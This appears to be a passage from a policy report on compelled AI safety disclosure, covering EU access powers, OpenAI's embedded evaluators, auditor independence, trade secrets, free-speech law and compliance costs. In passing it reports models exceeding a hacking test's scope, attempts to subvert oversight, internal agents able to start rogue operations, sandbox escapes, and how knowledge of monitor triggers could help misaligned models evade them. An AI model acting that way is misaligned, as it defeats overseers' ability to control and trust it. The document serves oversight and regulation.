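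Article 92 doesn't specifically mention reasoning traces, weights or logs, so a provider might offer an ordinary API and argue that this is enough. It wouldn't be enough for some questions. For example, the AI Office has asked OpenAI and Anthropic whether new models are harder to monitor, and testers who saw only final answers couldn't compare how much of its reasoning each model writes out. The AI Office should therefore state in its request what access it needs and why. Providers may also argue that a model still in testing falls outside the Act.

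In August, the AI Office appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist whose subjects include model testing and evaluation, as its lead scientific adviser. His team will need secure facilities as well as expertise, because a government tester that can't contain a model may cause the kind of incident it is trying to prevent. On 3 August, the UK AI Security Institute told OpenAI that models from OpenAI and another lab had sometimes gone beyond the scope of a routine hacking test.

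### OpenAI's four evaluators

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced that staff from four organisations would assess its models from inside the company. Mills (2026) points out in *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents* that California sued OpenAI on the same day. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names the four organisations, and Mowshowitz (2026) collects many of their terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

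| Evaluator | What it will examine | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether training encouraged models to subvert oversight, whether they have tried, and whether monitors would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| Goodfire | Training runs, by analysing models' internal workings | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run that its own tests and monitors may have missed | METR sets priorities within that run |
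| Transluce | How well OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December |

METR's assignment is probably the most useful for detecting omissions, because METR can search for failures that OpenAI didn't know about and so couldn't have disclosed. Apollo will test specific claims, including the claim that models haven't attempted subversion during internal use.

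The access is narrower than the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators in September. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its own access isn't comparable to that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If someone who isn't on Apollo's approved list contacts its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

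OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said evaluators can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list, which helps an evaluator who already knows whom to ask for. But an employee with a serious concern may be unwilling to approach an evaluator if the company will hear about it.

Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions, so regulators would know what to ask about.

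A more serious gap in Transluce's agreement is that Transluce can't publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally, though it will have access to at least one. A public report could leave out the most dangerous model, such as the one behind most of the attack on Hugging Face. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and a regulator with the power to demand documents should ask for them.

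### Amodei's proposal and the example of banking

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedded evaluators, comparing them to the supervisors whom banking regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejected the comparison because METR has too few staff and only as much authority as Anthropic chooses to give it, whereas a bank can't remove its supervisors.

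Amodei's November proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, partly answers this objection. He called for legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside frontier labs, and would let the government block risky training. An evaluator with a legal right to be there could report bad news without risking its access. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture".

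Even supervisors who work inside a company and have legal powers can miss a great deal. US bank examiners were working inside JPMorgan Chase in 2012 when its traders lost at least $6.2 billion in the "London Whale" affair. Senate investigators found that the bank had left important data out of its reports to its regulator, and that the regulator had tolerated incomplete reports and failed to follow up on repeated breaches of risk limits. Evaluators inside an AI company would need to take data directly from its systems and have time to investigate anything that looked odd.

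### Who pays, who chooses and who publishes?

An evaluator that depends on a developer for income or access has a reason to be lenient. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators shouldn't hold the company's shares or depend on it financially or operationally. METR took no payment for its autumn work with Anthropic, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Transluce isn't accepting payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI will cover its computing costs. Goodfire's independence is more open to question. Mowshowitz thinks its work looks much like contract work for OpenAI, and cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

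Evaluators who refuse payment from developers can still have personal ties to them. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw. This is a real conflict, but few people understand frontier models well enough to evaluate them, and many of those people know each other. Regulators could at least require evaluators to disclose these relationships, and bar them from joining a company they have recently assessed.

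The developer usually also chooses the evaluator. Anthropic selected METR, and each member of Transluce's team needs OpenAI's approval, although OpenAI says it screens them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that who chooses and pays an auditor matters a lot. Factories there normally hired and paid their own pollution auditors. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013) assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which of them mattered most. A pollution reading is also much easier to recheck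 than a judgement about whether a model is deceptive.

Developers have been loosening their control over publication. Anthropic could veto publication of METR's spring review and of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which METR published in October. Anthropic redacted nothing in either. For the November assessment, METR agreed to let Anthropic redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether they affected METR's findings.

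Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's reason is plausible, but readers have to trust METR's judgement on the most important points. A regulator could read the unredacted version without revealing confidential information to competitors.

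In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible so that others can judge the evaluators too. If evaluators publish only a verdict, a company can hire a lenient evaluator without anybody noticing. Cotra also thinks companies' current safety claims are too vague for anyone to verify cleanly, so investigators should first produce better evidence about the risks. Cotra works at METR but was giving a personal view.

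The timing of publication can matter as much as redactions. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before findings are published. A delay makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could use, but it needs a fixed limit, or the company could replace the model before the public learns about its problems.

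### Government testers or private auditors?

Government testers can have powers that a private group can't get from a contract, and their jobs don't depend on a developer's goodwill. The AI Office can demand access under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, and the Commission can fine a company that refuses. Officials can also compare confidential records from several developers, and some can use classified information about weapons or cyberattacks.

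Governments often struggle to recruit and pay people who could work at a frontier lab, and the AI Office's safety team is already small. A government may also want its own country's companies to win, or use their models in its armed forces, and either could make it reluctant to find a serious problem. Government testers don't necessarily publish more than private ones.

Private auditors can usually hire faster and specialise, and the same team can examine companies in several countries. In early 2026 METR examined four developers, more than any company's own report could have covered. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue operations, but couldn't make them highly robust.

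The weakness of private auditing is that developers can look for the most lenient auditor. The FTC's interest in METR could also make developers warier of giving evaluators access.

A regulator could combine private evaluation with its own testing. It could accredit private evaluators, assign them to developers, pay them from a fee charged to the whole industry, and receive their full findings directly, while keeping a small team to repeat some of the tests. The AI Office could already try part of this by appointing independent experts under Article 92. In the United States, most of this would need new legislation, because the current federal arrangement leaves companies to hire their own auditors.

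## What are the costs and legal limits of compelled disclosure?

A filing detailed enough for a regulator to check can also cause harm. An attacker could use a description of a monitor to get past it, and a plaintiff's lawyer could cite a frank account of a failure as evidence. Developers also argue that some disclosure laws violate their right to free speech and that all of them take up staff time.

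### Attackers and competitors

Elon Musk's company xAI has made the trade-secret objection most forcefully. It is suing California over AB 2013, which has required developers to publish summaries of their training data since January 2026. In its complaint, quoted in Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*, xAI argues that the law "hands competitors a roadmap" for developing models like its own. A rival that learned which datasets had improved a model, and in what proportions, could skip months of expensive experiments.

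AB 2013 requires much less than that. A developer has to describe the general sources of its data, give the data's approximate size, and state whether it includes copyrighted, personal or synthetic material (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026, *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*). In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI's request to block the law while the case continues. He accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret, but found that xAI hadn't identified its secrets specifically enough to separate them from general knowledge in the field, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (2026), which supports the law, says xAI has already complied without apparent harm to its business.

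The details that help attackers and competitors mostly explain how to do something, whereas a regulator often needs to know how well something worked. A developer could publish that its monitors missed 12% of planted misconduct without describing the cases they missed. An attacker would learn that about one attempt in eight might go unnoticed, but not how to improve those odds. A detail can also become less dangerous over time, as the table's rough judgements show.

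| Detail | Who could exploit it | How long the danger lasts | Suitable treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flaw in a sandbox | Attackers and misaligned models | Until developers fix it | File at once, publish after the fix |
| What triggers a monitor's alerts | Attackers and misaligned models | As long as the monitor is in use | Regulator only |
| The mixture of training data | Competitors | Until rivals catch up | Regulator only, if it needs the detail at all |
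| The monitors' overall miss rate | Few people | Short, if the developer improves the monitors | Publish |
| The time taken to halt a training job | Few people | Short | Publish |

Sensitive details that developers file confidentially can still become public. Agencies' files can leak, which is a good reason not to collect secrets that officials have no use for. Some laws also let the agency publish secrets later. Oregon, for example, requires drug makers to report costs, revenues and prices, and the state may publish their trade secrets if it decides that this is in the public interest.

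The drug industry's trade association, PhRMA, argued that such publication would always take its members' property without compensation. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, rejected that claim in 2025. According to FindLaw, the court weighed the economic impact, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action. PhRMA (2026) has asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, arguing that a drug maker could never win compensation under this ruling. Lawmakers writing an AI statute could avoid much of this dispute by listing in advance the fields the agency may publish.

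Delayed publication suits information that is dangerous only for a while. Security researchers often give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. An AI developer could report a flaw to the regulator immediately, and the regulator could publish it once it is fixed or after a set period, whichever came first.

### When does compelled disclosure violate free speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to make people and companies speak, as well as its power to silence them. A company could reasonably object to a law that made it publish the government's view of its product or take a side in a political argument. Sokhansanj and Arnold describe three tests that courts use.

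| Test | Where it applies | What the government must show | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Most laws that dictate what someone says | A compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law | The law rarely survives |
| Intermediate scrutiny | Commercial speech | A law that directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary | The law may survive |
| *Zauderer* review | "Purely factual and uncontroversial" commercial disclosures | A reasonable connection to a substantial interest, without an undue burden | Most laws survive |

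The third test is named after a 1985 case about a lawyer's advertisements. In the narrowest sense, commercial speech proposes a sale. Courts have extended the category to information about actual or possible transactions, but they disagree about how far it extends and what makes a fact controversial. The Ninth Circuit let a city require shops to warn customers about federal limits on mobile-phone radiation. But courts have blocked cancer warnings about the weedkiller glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the risk. A law that made developers print "this model may escape human control" on their websites could be blocked for the same reason.

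The Ninth Circuit took a strict view of compelled disclosure in 2024. California had ordered large social media companies to tell its attorney general twice a year whether and how they defined hate speech, disinformation and four other kinds of content. A company that omitted or misrepresented this information risked a penalty of up to $15,000 per violation per day. X Corp., which owns the platform formerly called Twitter, sued to block the law.

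In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), Judge Milan Smith accepted that a company's existing terms of service might be commercial speech, but not its opinions about those terms or its reasons for them. The state had defended the law as a transparency measure, and he replied that the relevant question was "transparency into what?" He applied strict scrutiny and found that the reports on the six categories probably failed it. He suggested that a narrower law might require a company to disclose a sample of removed posts without explaining why it had removed them, though he didn't promise that such a law would survive.

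### xAI's challenge and the climate ruling

Bernal reached a different result on AB 2013, at least for now. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) quotes his reasoning that the summaries are probably commercial speech because they help people decide which model to use. xAI argued that the law was really meant to root out certain biases in training data, but Bernal noted that this language came from a supporter's testimony and that the law did not require companies to discuss bias. He applied intermediate scrutiny and found that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility" of winning, but not a likelihood.

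On 18 November 2026, xAI asked the Ninth Circuit to reverse that decision. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the court hadn't ruled by 28 November. The law remains in force. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad win for xAI could endanger SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois. A spokesperson for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which backs California in the case, told Transformer that xAI's chance of winning was "probably pretty low".

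According to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026), AI researchers have told the appeals court that hidden training data can conceal contamination, where a model has already seen the tests used to judge it. Contamination would matter for alignment tests too. But the high-level summary AB 2013 requires probably wouldn't reveal it, so AB 2013 is more useful as a test of the law on compelled speech than as a source of evidence about dangerous models.

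A ruling on climate disclosure may help show which facts a state can compel AI developers to disclose. On 9 November 2026, a divided Ninth Circuit panel ruling on two California laws let the state require large companies to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. The panel found it probably unconstitutional to require companies to report the emissions of their suppliers and customers or to publish an assessment of their climate-related financial risks. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) reports that the majority objected to the risk-assessment requirement because it compelled "subjective ideological assessments". The ruling is preliminary, and further appeals are likely.

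By this reasoning, a developer's count of its own monitored sessions resembles a company's report of its own emissions. The summaries of catastrophic risk assessments that SB 53 makes large developers publish look more like the climate-risk reports. California could reply that a developer only has to describe tests of its own product, and needn't take a position on a contested public question. That is a decent argument, but it might not win. A law that required developers to report the failure rate on a named test would be legally safer than one that required them to say whether AI might cause a catastrophe, and would give readers more information.

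Models that only the developer's staff use are harder to fit into the commercial category, because Bernal's reasoning depends on customers comparing products. The climate ruling tied companies' emissions to investors' decisions, so a state could instead argue that investors also need to know whether a developer can control the models that do its research.

### Reports to a regulator

A requirement to file information confidentially may be easier to defend than a requirement to make a public statement. In *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025), the Oregon drug-price case, the Ninth Circuit distinguished laws that require reports to an agency from laws that make a company speak directly to the public. Companies already report medical-device accidents, chemical use and executive pay to federal agencies, and governments often publish what they receive.

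It makes sense to distinguish between requiring a company to warn the public and requiring it to report to an agency. A company that has to put a warning on its own website gives its customers a message it may disagree with, and they may think it agrees. When it answers an agency's question, the agency decides what to tell the public. In *Riley* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made professional fundraisers tell donors how much of the money raised had reached charities, but said the state could collect the same figures and publish them itself.

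The Ninth Circuit thought that ordinary reports to agencies shouldn't face strict scrutiny by default, but it left the question open because Oregon's law survived intermediate scrutiny anyway. Reports can still face strict scrutiny when they go to an official. X Corp.'s reports would have gone to the attorney general. In another 2024 case, *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the same court applied strict scrutiny to confidential reports in which online businesses had to judge whether their services might harm children. In *Stolfi*, the court attributed both decisions to the laws' demands for opinions. A regulator therefore takes less legal risk by asking how often a model disabled a monitor than by asking whether its answers are harmful to society.

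The Supreme Court could change these rules. On 22 June 2026 it asked the federal government whether it should hear PhRMA's appeal, according to Law360's *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law*. Morgan (2026), in *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech*, estimates that the Court does this for about a dozen of the thousands of petitions it receives each term, and reads the request as a sign of interest. xAI filed a brief in the case in March, according to the Supreme Court's docket for *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America, Petitioner v. Sean O'Day* (2026). If the Court held that strict scrutiny applied to most mandatory reports, even SB 53's confidential summaries on internal use would be at risk. Subpoenas are probably safer, because courts review investigative demands under separate, fairly lenient rules.

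### Do lawsuits make companies vague?

A company's lawyers have to assume that an opponent will read whatever it discloses. For example, an illustrator who suspects a model was trained on their drawings could use an AB 2013 summary to find a dataset worth checking. Law360's *Grok Draws 3 Copyright Suits Over AI Training With Books* reports that two publishers and a group of authors have sued the companies behind xAI's model Grok, alleging that the companies pirated books for training. A lawyer facing suits like these would rather describe the training data as "publicly available text" than name a dataset.

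There is little direct evidence that lawsuits make AI safety reports vaguer. In a copyright case against it, Meta identified only nine magazine issues, spanning 17 years, that it had used to train its AI. The judge told Meta's lawyer that the idea it had used only nine "seems rather fanciful to me", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*. A regulator with a vague filing and no power to ask follow-up questions would be in a weaker position than the judge, who could question Meta's disclosure.

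Lawmakers can reduce the legal risk of disclosure without granting immunity, as Congress did in US road-safety law. States feared that if they listed dangerous roads to get federal safety money, crash victims would use the lists against them. Congress therefore barred people from using this material in damages suits. In *Pierce County v. Guillen* (2003), a man whose wife had died at an intersection in Washington State sought the county's accident records. The Supreme Court upheld the protection but read it to cover only information that an agency had compiled or collected for the federal programme, so it didn't protect accident reports that the sheriff had collected for ordinary police work.

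A similar rule for AI could stop private plaintiffs from using an incident report as evidence but still let them demand the original logs. A company could then tell the regulator that it had ignored an alert without the report being used against it in a victim's lawsuit. The rule shouldn't protect false reports or stop the regulator from penalising the conduct described in a report.

With this protection, a victim might still never learn which logs to ask for, and would have to pay experts to reconstruct what the company had already explained to the state. Courts would also put less pressure on companies to fix their safeguards. The protection isn't worth these losses if the reports stay vague, so lawmakers should offer it only for complete answers to specific questions. Asking for numbers also helps, because a lawyer can soften a paragraph about monitoring more easily than a miss rate. Even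 with the protection, companies would still have a separate incentive not to look for incidents.

### What do the duties cost?

Good estimates of the cost are rare. In 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring quarterly reports from frontier developers and estimated that these would take all the companies together about 5,000 hours a year. That is roughly two and a half full-time jobs, or $1 million at an assumed $200 an hour. The estimate covers only reporting, so running the tests would add to the cost. Outside evaluation needs more people. Apollo's six staff working inside OpenAI for four months is equivalent to one person working for two years, not counting the OpenAI staff who help them.

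Opponents of disclosure laws often expect much higher costs. They warned that California's climate rules would impose "massive costs" on businesses, according to Stempel (2026), *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws*. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project says xAI hasn't identified any concrete burden from AB 2013. For a frontier developer, the loss of engineers' time may matter more than the money, since the engineers who can best answer questions about a monitor are often the ones who should be improving it.

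Reporting costs can help large companies keep out small ones because much of the work is the same for a company of any size. If compliance cost $2 million a year, it would take 20% of revenue at a start-up with $10 million, 0.4% at a company with $500 million, and 0.004% at one with $50 billion. SB 53 avoids most of this problem by reserving its heavier duties for developers with revenues above $500 million. AB 2013 has no revenue threshold, though the summaries it requires take much less work.

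A revenue threshold could also exempt a well-funded start-up that trains a highly capable model before it has many customers. California would require such a company to publish almost no safety information. A better exemption might depend on capability or computing power, with a simpler reporting form for companies with few staff. Even a small developer should be able to report that its model escaped a sandbox.

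For large developers, duplicate reporting may be a bigger nuisance than any single report. If a model escaped and broke into another company, its developer could have to report within 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York from January 2027 and five days under the EU's Code of Practice, provided the incident met each definition. The three regulators could agree on one form for the core questions, and each could add a short annex for its own law. This wouldn't require Congress to override state laws. SB 53 already allows California's Office of Emergency Services to accept incident reports made under equivalent federal rules.

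A shared report would also make figures easier to compare, because "monitoring coverage" would mean the same thing in California and the EU. But regulators could no longer catch a company describing one risk differently in two filings. They might also agree to include only easy questions. Each regulator should therefore keep the right to ask its own follow-up questions.

### Less disclosure, or a different recipient?

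The security and trade-secret objections mostly concern who receives a detail and when. A developer can tell only the regulator what triggers a monitor, and can disclose a flaw publicly after fixing it. Fear of lawsuits is likewise a better reason to limit how people may use a report than to leave information out of it.

The free-speech objection is a reason to compel fewer opinions on contested questions. A law that compels such opinions might not survive a court challenge even if they are sent to a regulator, as *NetChoice* showed. The objection is much weaker when a law compels facts about a company's own tests and operations, although the Supreme Court may change that.

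Of the four considerations, only cost counts against every additional question, no matter who receives the answer. The burden is heaviest for small developers, and the cost is hardest to justify for questions that careful and careless companies would answer the same way.
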